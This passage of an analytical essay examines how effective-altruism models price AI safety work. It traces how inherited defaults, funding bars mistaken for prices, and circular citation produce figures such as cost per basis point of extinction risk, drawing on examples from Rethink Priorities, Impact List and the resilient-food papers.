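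For each recipient, Rethink Priorities estimates how much good another $1 million would do and how quickly that falls as the recipient gets more money. Where possible, it asks the funds for data, and otherwise it makes its own estimates from existing research and expert views. To judge how quickly returns diminish, it draws on internal assessments, outside experts and the managers of the funds. Fund managers know best which grants they would make next, but they have an interest in believing those grants would be valuable.

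Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists two alignment-difficulty numbers among the model's uncertain inputs. One is the share of total extinction risk that comes from AI rather than from biological or nuclear threats. The other is how much particular projects can lower those risks. Rethink Priorities says it reached its best guesses by consulting "experts in our network", and that it doesn't think the effective altruism community has good answers to many of these questions. Small changes in these shares of risk can shift a large part of the allocation.

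The responsiveness figure behind the AI recipient is therefore expert judgement, as NunoSempere's was, though Rethink Priorities uses it in a far more detailed model. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that most inputs are still single best guesses, while the methodology page refers to probability distributions for all of them. The difference matters for AI because a single guess doesn't show the chance that a project does nothing or makes things worse.

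### The published scores for AI

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores for several recipients, using data from March 2026. The scores count years of human life, with smaller amounts for health and income, and give less weight to later effects. The underlying data measure impact per $1 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*. The second column largely excludes the most optimistic outcomes. Results count in full up to the 97.5th percentile, then their weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th.

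| Recipient | Ordinary expected value | Most optimistic outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The scores are so large because they include everyone who might live if humanity survives. Each score multiplies a reduction in risk by the size of the future, so readers can't tell directly from it how far the AI fund lowers the risk. In this example, effects more than 500 years away count at a tenth of their full value, so the AI fund's score corresponds to about 1.1 × 10³¹ years of life per $1 million before that discount. If the future holds 1.1 × 10³⁷ years of life, $1 million removes one microprobability of risk, which implies $100 million per basis point. The future could equally be a hundred times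 smaller, in which case $1 million removes a hundred microprobabilities, or one basis point.

Comparing only the catastrophe funds avoids this difficulty, provided the model assigns the same value to human survival whichever danger threatens it. If so, the first column implies that a dollar to the biosecurity fund lowers the risk about ten times as much as a dollar to the AI fund. When Rethink Priorities uses these scores to allocate an imaginary $100 million, it gives $60 million to biosecurity, $40 million to nuclear risk and nothing to AI.

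The second column helps explain the AI fund's low score. Discounting the most optimistic outcomes lowers the AI fund's score by about 2.8 × 10³¹ and the biosecurity fund's by about 1.2 × 10³¹. The best outcomes of AI work are thus worth more than twice as much as those of biosecurity work. The AI fund scores lower overall because its other outcomes are, on balance, harmful enough to almost cancel these gains.

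Because the AI fund's expected value is a small difference between two large quantities, a small change in either can change it a lot. It would fall below zero if the harmful outcomes were 5% worse, and it would exceed the biosecurity fund's if they were half as bad. The most important AI input may therefore be the chance that safety work backfires and the damage it does when that happens. NunoSempere left this possibility out of his estimate, and the log-uniform method and the logistic curve also exclude it because they assume more work can only help.

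These scores also depend on an assumption that has little to do with AI safety research. In a discussion of the launch, a team member explained that the model mostly assumes a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period after which the risk of catastrophe drops. If so, lowering the risk for a few years can secure a very long future. If the danger never subsided, the same reduction would be worth far less. The team would like to add other ways the risk could change over time.

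In the same discussion, Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, explained the source of another AI input. The model cuts the value of work on other causes by 40% to allow for the chance that AI ends the world or makes today's projects irrelevant. That figure doesn't come from a rigorous model. Davis informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgement.

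Davis doesn't expect the exact value to matter much, because raising the cut to 90% doesn't send much more money to AI. He would still like to replace it with an estimate from a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Such a panel could also estimate how much risk another $100 million of AI safety grants would remove, and how much it might add.

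## Values inherited from earlier models

Many modellers copy a value for responsiveness from an earlier model or tool, because estimating it from scratch takes time and rarely settles an argument. A value copied without a new estimate is called an inherited default.

Copying is sometimes sensible. Rethink Priorities took the global health figures in its 2023 tool from other organisations, including GiveWell, because it expected them to be as reliable as anything it could produce itself. The figures were single numbers, so it added ranges to express its own uncertainty. GiveWell's estimates are based on trials, so a modeller who copies them is still relying on evidence, though indirectly.

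Figures for what AI safety work achieves usually began as somebody's assumption. A reader has to trace a model's figure to the first person who wrote it down to learn whether that person measured it, asked experts for it or assumed it. Later citations add no support, and whoever copies the figure may drop a condition or change a unit.

### How "a doubling" became $100 million a year

In 2017, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, published a profile of AI risk by Robert Wiblin. The profile scored the problem on three scales and gave an estimate with each score. It put the chance of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years at 1 to 10% and funding at $10 million a year, and it estimated that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%.

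Wiblin warned that the profile was of "medium depth", based partly on interviews with at least five people with relevant expertise, and probably had gaps. He said that nobody knew how hard the problem was and that progress might be fast or slow. He expected fairly rapid progress at first, because so few people had worked on the problem that the easiest discoveries were still available. These are reasons to think that extra effort would help, but not reasons to choose 1% over 0.1% or 10%.

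In 2022, a forum post asked whether existential risks would still be a top priority for somebody who cared only about people alive today. Its author needed a cost per life for AI safety, and credited 80,000 Hours with an estimate that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. The author didn't know how long the spending had to last and assumed 30 years. For the risk level, the author used Ord's 10% in place of Wiblin's range. With eight billion people alive, the calculation was

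cost per life = ($100 million × 30) ÷ (8 billion × 1% × 10%) = $375

The $100 million is ten times the funding that Wiblin listed in 2017, when doubling the effort would have cost another $10 million a year. The reason for the difference is unclear. 80,000 Hours may have used the larger sum in another version of the profile, or somebody may have updated the figure as the field grew.

The author was also unsure whether the 1% reduction was absolute or relative, and thought relative more reasonable. Wiblin's wording supports that choice, because he described a reduction in "the size of the existing risk". An absolute reduction of one percentage point would also have eliminated all the risk at the low end of his range.

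The table changes the inputs to the calculation.

| Change | Cost per life | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| None | $375 | $300 million |
| The 1% is an absolute reduction | $37.50 | $30 million |
| Extra spending is $10 million a year | $37.50 | $30 million |
| Spending lasts 10 years | $125 | $100 million |
| Spending lasts 100 years | $1,250 | $1 billion |
| Risk level is 1%, the bottom of Wiblin's range | $3,750 | $3 billion |
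| Extra spending is $10 million a year and risk level is 1% | $375 | $300 million |

The last row matches the original answer only because its two changes cancel out, so a matching total doesn't prove that somebody copied the inputs correctly. The post's main comparison depends largely on the risk level. The author put GiveWell's cost per life at $4,500, which makes AI safety look 12 times as cost-effective with a 10% risk but only 1.2 times with a 1% risk.

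The post's author called the estimates rough, treated results within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other as similar, and noted that the best AI projects might be far better than the average. These caveats are in the text and footnotes, but the table of results shows $375 with no range. The post omits Wiblin's warnings about gaps in the research and the unknown difficulty of the problem.

Even the author probably didn't believe the $375 per life figure. In a footnote, the author said they would, if anything, be more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours about how much safety work helps. Elsewhere in the post, the author wasn't convinced that an extra $30 million of AI safety spending would cut the risk by more than one in a million, but the $375 figure implies a cut of ten in a million. Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference, since the $375 is an average over $3 billion of spending.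 But the simplest explanation is that the author borrowed a figure more optimistic than their own view.

One commenter guessed that spending on existential risk beyond the first $1 billion would be 10 to 100 times less effective. That would raise the cost per life from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, and most of that range is above GiveWell's cost per life.

Wiblin's original wording partly allowed for this, because the cost of a doubling rises as the field grows. Doubling the field's effort in 2025 would have cost at least $351 million, the amount that Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. Keeping up that extra spending for 30 years to remove 1% of a 10% risk would cost at least $1,300 per life saved, or about $1 billion per basis point of risk removed. A modeller who inherits "1% per doubling" includes this increase, which "$100 million a year" omits, but still has to ask whether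 a doubling in 2026 achieves what Wiblin expected of one in 2017. In the student's calculator, a doubling achieves five times what Wiblin expected.

### Borrowing a figure from another danger

Some modellers borrow their figure for responsiveness from research on a different risk, as Lewis did with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure for biological risks. Lewis named the source and warned that the model had almost innumerable limitations. A figure for biological risks isn't necessarily informative about AI, because better hospitals and disease surveillance might contain a pandemic but might do nothing about an AI system that seeks power.

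The amount also changed as people borrowed it. Lewis, who claimed only to use "something like" the original assumption, arrived at $100 billion for a 1% relative reduction, whereas Greaves and MacAskill took $250 billion from the same paper.

The 2022 post has a similar problem within a single set of calculations. Its author began with $250 billion for a 1% reduction in biological risk, which gives about $104,000 per life. Because the underlying paper called this estimate conservative, the author chose a best guess of $1,000 per life, which implies that the same reduction would cost $2.4 billion. The author knew of no estimate for nuclear war, and assumed that spending would reduce nuclear risk as much as it reduces biological risk. But the nuclear calculation uses $25 billion, not $250 billion or $2.4 billion.

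| Cost of removing 1% of the nuclear risk | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| $250 billion, the biological starting point | $12,500 |
| $25 billion, used in the post | $1,250 |
| $2.4 billion, implied by the biological best guess | $120 |

The rows all rest on the same evidence about nuclear war, but they rank work on it very differently. The published figure of $1,250 makes that work look about a third as cost-effective as AI safety. With the lowest figure it would be three times as cost-effective, and with the highest it would be less cost-effective than GiveWell's charities.

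### Rethink Priorities' 2023 defaults

Rethink Priorities described its 2023 tool as still under development. Users could enter their own ranges for every input, but the tool came with several hypothetical projects already filled in. One was an "AI misalignment megaproject" costing at least $8 billion. Users reported these default settings for it:

- a 97.3% chance that the project has no effect
- if it has an effect, a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad
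- a bad effect 30% as large as a good one.

The tool ran 150,000 simulations. In each, it drew a value for every input and then randomly determined whether the project worked, failed or backfired. In many simulations, a project that worked still made no difference, because humanity would have survived without it or suffered a catastrophe anyway.

The team had planned to offer defaults based on the best evidence and expert opinion. According to replies under Rethink Priorities' announcement, the team struggled to agree on the values and decided not to endorse any. One team member told users to put "very little trust" in the project defaults. Another called them a flexible starting point rather than the team's answers.

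Some defaults were compromises that may not have matched anyone's best guess. By default, the tool counted effects over the next 1,000 years. A commenter found this much too short for somebody who cares about the far future and several times too long for an ordinary argument about protecting people alive today. A team member replied that the team had disagreed about the number and settled on something in between. The same commenter asked why the AI megaproject was more likely to fail than a small AI project, when a larger project should have a better chance of achieving something. The team member agreed and said they would probably update the templates.

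The team defended the 97.3% with a general argument, despite its precision. Alignment might be so hard that no amount of money would solve it in time, or so easy that the money wasn't needed. In between, persuading companies and governments to adopt the solution could still be very difficult. This argument makes a high chance of failure plausible but gives no reason to prefer 97.3% to, say, 80%. In the same reply, the team member accepted that the estimate should perhaps give the project a somewhat higher chance of having an effect and a lower chance that the effect is good.

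### What happened to the megaproject's numbers

Other people soon quoted the defaults. One later forum commenter used the 97.3% and the chance of backfiring to show how a model can prompt people to consider harm. The commenter repeated the main caveat, describing the values as placeholders that users could change and the exact results as not very meaningful.

In another set of notes, a user was surprised that the megaproject had no effect in more than 99.6% of simulations. The user had expected spending on that scale to have an effect in over 10% of possible worlds, and thought this intuition might have been wrong, though the notes also described the inputs as placeholders. The result came largely from the default 97.3% chance of no effect, which meant the project could matter in at most 2.7% of simulations, whatever the other settings were.

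The same notes record that the megaproject saved the equivalent of 154 years of healthy life per $1,000, but only 27 when the user counted just the middle 99.9% of outcomes. More than four-fifths of the estimated benefit therefore came from the most extreme 0.1% of outcomes, or about 150 of the 150,000 simulations. Rethink Priorities warned that when users included a long future, even the sign of the average could change from one run to the next, and that the results became stable only after billions of simulations. An estimate copied from the tool may therefore reflect chance variation as well as the team's placeholders.

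According to NunoSempere, the tool's defaults give a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. The 0.6% figure matches a calculation by a commenter under the announcement, who started with a 3% chance of success, applied "a bunch of multipliers" and arrived at about 0.6% over the next century. Another user then pointed out that the 3% was the rounded chance of any effect, good or bad, and that the calculation left out the possibility of backfiring.

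A simple correction is possible if the multipliers are otherwise right. Only 70% of the effects are good, and the other 30% do 30% as much harm as a good effect does good. The expected reduction is therefore

0.6% × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37%

If this is an absolute reduction, it equals 37 basis points, and each basis point costs roughly $220 million to $550 million, about 64% more than without the correction. One user's notes list the top of the budget range as $28 billion instead of $20 billion, which would raise the upper cost per basis point by 40%.

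It is hard to tell whether the reduction is absolute or relative. Rethink Priorities' announcement says the team measured effectiveness by the proportional reduction in yearly risk. But a commenter quoted the tool's description of a smaller AI project as reducing "absolute existential risk by a factor" between 0.000001 and 0.000055, which could mean either. If the 0.37% is a relative reduction in a 10% risk, the cost would be $2.2 billion to $5.5 billion per basis point.

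NunoSempere's mistaken conversion makes the project look better to a funder. At $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, it costs less than even his low funding bar of $5.4 million, but at either of the corrected prices it costs far more.

NunoSempere kept two caveats: the project might do harm, and the numbers illustrate how to compare projects and aren't a recommended funding bar. He left out the team's advice to distrust the defaults. These prices shouldn't be used in a new model as Rethink Priorities' estimate of what AI safety work costs, because the team never endorsed the inputs and a user did the multiplication.

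### The resilient-food papers and the first $3 billion

Several academic papers compare AI safety with work on resilient foods, which are ways of feeding people if a disaster blocks sunlight or disables industry. At least one of the researchers who wrote them works at ALLFED, an organisation that promotes such foods. The papers find that ALLFED's work is very likely more cost-effective than AI safety, while outside analyses have found a smaller difference between the two.

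For AI safety, the papers assume that returns grow with the logarithm of spending, up to about $3 billion. Once the field has spent that much, lowering the risk by one microprobability costs $2.5 million by their median estimate, or $250 million per basis point.

A modeller who uses this price also inherits the assumption that total spending is $3 billion. With logarithmic returns, the cost of the next unit of risk reduction is proportional to everything spent so far. The same assumptions give $25 million per basis point at $300 million of total spending, and $2.5 billion at $30 billion. In 2026, one of the researchers acknowledged that the world would spend far more on AI safety than the papers had assumed, but doubted that the comparison had changed much, partly because nuclear and pandemic risks had also grown.

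The papers' price can be converted into an effect per doubling and compared with Wiblin's. Going from $1.5 billion to $3 billion would remove

ln 2 × $3 billion ÷ $2.5 million ≈ 830 microprobabilities

or about eight basis points. If AI carries a 10% risk, that is a relative reduction of 0.8%, close to Wiblin's 1%. The similarity could be a coincidence, because people who think that safety work helps a little may naturally choose a number near 1%. It could also mean that both values go back to the same guess. A reader would have to trace the papers' inputs to find out, as a match between two results can't show where either came from.

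### Defaults assembled by language models

Impact List, a 2026 website that ranks philanthropists, automates much of the copying. It sorts donations into 28 causes and gives each cause a cost per life saved. Its creator uses language models from Anthropic and OpenAI to synthesise existing analyses, many by effective altruists, and reviews some of the results by hand. Each cause has a page that lists the assumptions and explains the calculation. Users can change the values and share a link to the resulting ranking.

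According to *Introducing Impact List*, AI existential risk is the most cost-effective cause under the default assumptions, which put the cost at $1.2 million per microprobability, or $120 million per basis point. If only the eight billion people alive today count, that is about $150 per life. The cost is about half the median in the resilient-food papers.

If an organisation has no estimate of its own, the site uses the cost per life of its cause, so donations to an excellent AI safety group and a useless one can earn the same credit. The software can vary the effect of donations by year, but the site doesn't yet use this feature, so a gift to an AI safety organisation in 2012, when the field was tiny, counts as much per dollar as one in 2026. This conflicts with the resilient-food papers, which assume logarithmic returns, under which the early gift would have achieved far more.

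ALLFED is an example of how such a default can develop. The site first gave ALLFED the numbers for disaster relief. After a researcher from ALLFED objected, the site's creator agreed that the group needed its own analysis, asked two language models to produce one and published the conversations. For long-term effects, the analysis started from a Rethink Priorities researcher's estimate for a hypothetical project costing $10 million to $100 million. The estimate was $260 million per basis point, with a 70% confidence interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.

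The analysis then tripled the cost per basis point, on the grounds that an ordinary donation to a resilient-food group would achieve less than the hypothetical project. It doubled the cost again for other work of this kind, to about $1.6 billion per basis point. The published assumptions retain some of the original caveats, including that the project was hypothetical and that the researcher spent only about ten hours on the first version and another five to ten revising it after feedback from ALLFED. The factors of three and two are new judgements that are not based on measurements. Together they raise the cost sixfold, while the original confidence interval spans a factor of more than 1,200.

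The researcher from ALLFED thought the first adjustment went in the wrong direction, because the group had received so little money that its next projects should be unusually cost-effective. The researcher also noticed that the models were inconsistent, because they marked down whichever kind of work had no published estimate. When estimating benefits this century, they marked down food trials because there was an evaluation only of policy work. When estimating long-term benefits, they marked down policy work because there was an estimate only for a food trial. The inconsistency is real, although the researcher has an interest in a higher score.

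Language models can search a large literature quickly and may well spot unit errors that people miss, but they can't find a measurement of responsiveness that nobody has made. The creator calls the estimates very approximate and says that the quality of the analysis is uneven, that users can't see the prompts, and that expert researchers could improve the results. The creator also decided against letting the models process users' corrections automatically, because the models tend to agree with users, and those with a stake in the results could shift the estimates.

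### The case for defaults

Few people could build a model that covers many causes without inheriting values from earlier models. One person can't do original research on all 28 of Impact List's categories, and a tool with dozens of empty boxes would put off most users. Rethink Priorities mainly wanted its tool to show how the choice of inputs affects the uncertainty of the results, and placeholders are good enough for that. If a small adjustment changes the sign of a project's estimated value, the user learns something about the model even if every default is wrong.

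Shared defaults also make some comparisons more reliable. Suppose two AI safety grants cost the same, and one removes 0.001% of the existing risk while the other removes 0.002%. The second is twice as cost-effective whether the risk is 3% or 30%, so an error in the inherited risk level doesn't affect the choice. Using different risk levels for the two grants would introduce a difference unrelated to their quality.

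This argument doesn't apply to comparisons between AI safety and bednets, because an error in the risk level affects only the AI safety estimate. It is also much weaker for responsiveness. Giving both grants the same inherited relative reduction in risk would make them look equally good, when the funder wants to know which one achieves more.

Publishing defaults also lets users question them and report errors, which they can't do with a funder's private judgements. One user of the 2023 tool noticed an implausibly short time in a default for shrimp welfare. Rethink Priorities traced it to a mistake in converting years to hours and fixed it. Another user noticed that preventing natural disasters looked about as cost-effective as AI alignment, even though natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction. The team explained that much of the value came from preventing smaller disasters.

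Errors are easiest to correct when they contradict something people already know, such as how long a shrimp takes to die. Few users know independently how much $1 billion would lower the risk from AI, so most have no better value to enter. One critic of the 2023 tool thought Rethink Priorities underestimated how many people would simply adopt its defaults, including the people it most wanted to influence. The critic suggested paying researchers to propose values and explain them. The team called the criticism fair and suggested offering several sets of defaults, based on different people's views, that users could switch between.

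Somebody who tried the questionnaire accompanying Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund asked for a note beside an animal welfare question explaining how its defaults were chosen. A useful note for an AI safety input would give the date of the original estimate, the size of the field at the time, whether the risk reduction is absolute or relative, and whether anybody measured it.

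## Circularity: when estimates rest on one another

When several models give similar prices for AI safety work, a reader may take the match as confirmation. If the later models inherited their inputs from the first, there is still only one estimate. Estimates can rest on one another in three ways:

- **Shared ancestry.** Two estimates both depend on the same earlier one. Lewis, Greaves and MacAskill, and the 2022 post about people alive today all took a price for reducing biological risk from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, so the three together contain one piece of evidence about that price.
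- **A loop.** An estimate comes back as evidence for itself. Suppose Ann guesses that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, Bob copies her guess into his model, and Ann then cites Bob's model in support of her guess.
- **Back-solving.** Somebody treats a funding bar as a measurement of what money achieves. A funder says it would pay up to $100 million for a basis point, and a modeller writes that a basis point costs $100 million.

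### What ten related estimates are worth

Averaging many guesses cancels out only the errors that people don't share. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity equally well, and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about anybody else's, and if r is 1, everybody makes the same error. Write σ² for the variance of one person's error. The variance of the error in the group's average is then

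σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With independent errors it would be σ² ÷ n. The group is therefore worth as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Worth of 10 estimates | Worth of 100 estimates | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
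| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a slight correlation between respondents' errors can make a large survey much less informative. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 replies. If the errors in any two replies had a correlation of only 0.05, the average of all the replies would be about as accurate as the average of 20 independent ones.

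Nobody can calculate r for AI risk without knowing the true answer. The spread of the guesses doesn't reveal r either, and it can make their mean look much more accurate than it is. Suppose each of ten people is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, the geometric mean of their guesses is typically wrong by a factor of about two. If r is 0.8, the mean is typically wrong by a factor of about eight, but the guesses typically lie within a factor of three of it, because people who share most of their error give similar answers. A statistician who assumed the errors were independent would conclude from that spread that the mean was accurate to within about 40%.

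### How one funding bar came about

Many later figures are based on Zhang's range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, which NunoSempere describes as a gut feeling about the pool of available grants. In the discussion under *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, Zhang described working backwards to a price from a project that people had first rejected but later thought worth funding, without much new evidence about it. Zhang then raised the price because other people probably rated the project's impact lower than Zhang did, and because more money might reach the field than funders' behaviour implied. When a reader asked, Zhang declined to name the project.

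The range therefore depends partly on Zhang's estimate of one project's effect, which nobody else can check. If Zhang overestimated that effect tenfold, the price per basis point was ten times too low before the adjustments. This does little harm while Zhang also evaluates the new grants, because the same optimism would inflate their estimated effects equally. But a less optimistic evaluator who used the same bar would reject grants that Zhang would have funded.

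In a note added in September 2022, Zhang called the numbers off-the-cuff and far from robust, but defended them partly because other people had independently arrived at similar ones. At least two of those people appear in the discussion. One, a friend of Zhang's, divided all the money available by all the remaining existential risk, then adjusted for the next grant being less cost-effective than the average one. For example, dividing $50 billion by Ord's total risk of one in six gives $30 million per basis point before the adjustment. Another was a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk.

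A reader asked whether the grantmaker was Oliver Habryka, who had separately answered $1 billion, because the same opinion would then count twice. It wasn't, but the estimates could still share errors, because all these people belonged to one small movement, knew roughly how much money it had and were looking at many of the same grants. The friend's method depends least on Zhang's, but it starts from a budget and a risk level, so it supports Zhang's view of what funders can afford more than any view of what grants achieve.

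### What a reduction is worth and what it costs

NunoSempere thinks confusion about such bars has inflated the apparent value of work on existential risk. He uses headphones as an example. Good ones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity, and he would probably pay $6,000 if he had to. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish.

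A basis point of risk can be priced the same way. With eight billion people alive, removing one basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation. A donor who could otherwise save lives for $5,000 each should be willing to pay up to $4 billion for that reduction. One answer to Zhang's question used this method with seven billion people and came to $3.5 billion. NunoSempere's own answer at the time valued the whole future and came to at least $70 billion.

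These figures are useful for choosing between existential risk and global health, but a donor who has already chosen existential risk needs to know the lowest cost at which any project can reduce that risk by a basis point. If one project can do it for $100 million, giving $4 billion to a different project for the same reduction wastes $3.9 billion.

NunoSempere proposes a ceiling to go with his low bar of $5.4 million. He imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces existential risk from 100% to zero. That comes to about $3 billion per basis point. He treats a higher price as a warning sign, because humanity couldn't afford to solve the whole problem at that rate. He based both figures on the size of a budget, not on evidence about any actual project.

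Using what a risk reduction is worth as its cost also fixes the result of a comparison with global health in advance. A modeller who enters $4 billion as the cost of a one-basis-point reduction will get $5,000 per life saved through AI safety, the same as through global health, because the $4 billion was derived by assuming $5,000 per life.

### Bars that became prices

The 2022 post about people alive today contains a clear case of back-solving. Besides its $375 per life for AI safety, it put general work on existential risk at $125 to $1,250 per life, which is Zhang's range divided by 800,000 lives. A commenter pointed out that the range was a proposal about what to fund. Proposing that GiveWell only support charities that save a life for $500 wouldn't show that any such charity existed.

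Zhang replied that the range depended on how much money the movement had, and that work on existential risk might still save present lives more cheaply than health charities do. This answered a separate complaint, that the range already assumed concern for future generations, but didn't show that anyone could buy a basis point of risk reduction for $100 million. Zhang also said that much of the range came from one afternoon of fairly clear thinking, followed by a few days of less careful thought and conversation.

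According to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa also derived his prices by working backwards from Zhang's, in a private document estimating the value of a wide range of effective altruist work. If Kwa's prices circulated without that explanation, they would look like independent support for Zhang's.

Vasco Grilo, whose list of individual estimates NunoSempere also mentions, went further and took a median of six bars.

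| Whose bar | Price per basis point | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | A deliberately cautious estimate for speeding up responses to new pathogens |
| An anonymous person | $1 billion | The geometric middle of a range from $100 million to $10 billion |
| Oliver Habryka | $1 billion | A "very rough gut estimate" |
| Linch Zhang | $300 million | The middle of the prices described above |
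| Simon Skade | $154 million | A judgement about the fifty-billionth dollar the movement spends |
| William Kiely | $100 million | An opinion about grants, worked backwards |

Grilo's median is 2.17 basis points per $1 billion, or about $460 million per basis point. Grilo first used it as a bar for judging whether a climate fund was among the best ways to reduce existential risk. A later essay by Grilo used the same median as an effect size, assuming that each dollar lowers the risk by about two parts in ten trillion. It multiplied this by 1.4 × 10⁵² expected future lives to get 3 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. Grilo set out this argument in order to reject it. A tenfold error in the median would hardly matter there, because 10⁵² is so large, but it would matter a great deal to a modeller who borrowed the $460 million figure to compare two AI safety grants.

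The median is also sensitive to individual answers and to the choice of units. Kiely introduced the $100 million answer as the result of "a wrong method", and removing it raises the median price to $1 billion. Removing Open Philanthropy's figure, which its own staff regarded as a lower bound on what money could achieve, lowers the median to $300 million. With all six answers, the median is the average of the middle two, which is $460 million if Grilo averages basis points per dollar but $650 million if Grilo averages dollars per basis point.

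The charity evaluator SoGive built a similar list, which also included Zhang, Habryka and Kiely. It adopted the list's median, $1 billion, as a tentative standard, but warned that such figures weren't robust enough for the most important decisions. At least one person on SoGive's list had seen Zhang's answer before giving their own, because they began by disagreeing with Zhang by name. SoGive's standard and Grilo's median are therefore drawn largely from the same conversation.

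People can use a list of bars to check estimates. One commenter calculated that a proposal to improve powerful institutions implied a cost of about $1 billion per basis point, and noted that this was within the range of values Grilo had collected, which runs from $100 million to $20 billion. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still fall within that range, and falling within it would only mean that somebody had once been willing to pay that much.

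### Proper uses of a bar

A Rethink Priorities researcher correctly kept the estimate separate from the bars when assessing the resilient-food project whose price Impact List later borrowed. At $260 million per basis point, the project was better than the team's median bar of $500 million but failed a stricter bar of $100 million. The bars probably weren't independent of Zhang's range, however, since Zhang worked on the same team, commented on the assessment and had named $100 million as a comfortable price.

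The researcher later added that the bars were probably out of date because the funding situation had changed. A bar depends on how much money is available. When funders lose money, they become choosier and pay less for a basis point, even though each project achieves as much as before. Anyone who read the bar as a price would conclude that the funders' losses had made the work more cost-effective.

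The reverse step, from an estimate to a bar, is also legitimate. *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks* starts from an estimate that spending on catastrophic risks buys 3.95 basis points per $1 billion, or one for about $250 million. It then calculates that a $10 million project would do as well if it achieved about 0.1% of the benefit of fully protecting the world from certain food shocks. The reasoning becomes circular if somebody later mistakes the $250 million bar for the considered view of funders and cites it in support of the estimate it came from.

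Economists would defend a limited version of back-solving. A funder with a fixed budget should buy the cheapest risk reductions first until the money runs out. The bar then equals the last grant's cost per basis point, so it describes what the next dollar buys. Zhang made a similar assumption in the discussion, expecting projects that funders barely accept to be about as good as those they barely reject.

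The defence works if funders know what their grants achieve. If they overestimate every effect by a factor of ten, their last grant will still seem to meet the bar exactly, but its true cost per unit of effect will be ten times higher. A modeller can fairly use a funder's bar as a record of what that funder believes about its weakest grant. The bar is then the same kind of evidence as any other expert guess about responsiveness, and the modeller should label it as one.

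### Loops

Kiely's answer shows how a loop could form. Kiely started from a statement by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that he expected Long-Term Future Fund grants to do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health grants. If saving a life through global health costs $4,250, the fund would have to save one for every $42.50 to $425. Multiplying by 800,000 lives gives $34 million to $340 million per basis point, which Kiely rounded to $100 million. Kiely repeated that this was the wrong way to find the cost.

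If a modeller now takes Kiely's range from a list, divides it by 800,000 lives and compares the result with global health, the fund will look 10 to 100 times as cost-effective. That result repeats Todd's expectation, because neither of the two calculations between them added any evidence. Grilo's list and SoGive's both included Kiely's answer, but a reader who saw only the medians wouldn't know that.

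Funders could create a slower loop. Zhang inferred a price from a project that people had become willing to fund. By 2022, according to the commenter who objected to the $125 to $1,250 per life, some grantmakers had begun to rely on funding bars like Zhang's. If their grants follow the bar, anyone who later infers a price from those grants will find roughly the same number and may report that it has held up well. NunoSempere warns of recursion problems when funders use one another as benchmarks. There is no public evidence that anyone has completed this loop, but it would be hard to notice because neither the grants behind the first price nor most funders' calculations are public.

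### Do Impact List and the resilient-food papers agree?

In 2026 an ALLFED researcher compared Impact List's cost estimate for AI safety, $1.2 million per microprobability, with the median of $2.5 million in the resilient-food papers, which the researcher had co-written. The researcher considered this pretty good agreement and used it to argue that the papers' comparison between AI safety and resilient foods still held.

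The two figures are within a factor of about two, but the papers' figure is very uncertain. In the 2022 paper, the 5th to 95th percentile range is about $100,000 to $50 million per microprobability. If Impact List had drawn its number at random from a bell curve fitted to that range on a logarithmic scale, the number would have been at least this close to the median about 30% of the time.

The figures also measure different things. The papers estimate the cost of the next microprobability after the field has spent $3 billion. *Introducing Impact List* acknowledges that the site doesn't yet distinguish the average effect of money from the effect of the next dollar. By default, the site counts only the next 100 years, while the papers estimate effects on the far future. If total spending had reached $10 billion by 2026, the papers' logarithmic rule would put the cost of the next microprobability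 at $8.3 million, about seven times Impact List's figure.

The $1.2 million is an input to Impact List's model, which doesn't calculate it from survey data or an experiment. *Introducing Impact List* explains that, to estimate lives saved for a risk like this one, the model needs a cost per microprobability, the share of the population affected, the change in each person's welfare, and the timing. Language models drew most of the inputs from existing research, much of it by effective altruists.

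The resilient-food papers belong to that body of research, as do Zhang's range, Grilo's median and Wiblin's 1% per doubling. The launch post doesn't list the works behind the AI figure, so we can't tell whether the papers were among them. Even if they weren't, the language models' sources would have included other guesses from the same movement. The agreement is therefore very weak evidence that either price is right, though it might be stronger evidence if Impact List's figure came from a source outside this literature.

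Circularity could arise here too. Impact List's creator told the researcher of plans to feed the suggestions, including the claim of agreement, to the language models. A model could then treat that claim as independent confirmation of the site's $1.2 million figure, when both could come from readings of the same literature. The creator could prevent this by recording which works contributed to each figure and telling the models not to count those works again.

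### Have the experts read each other?

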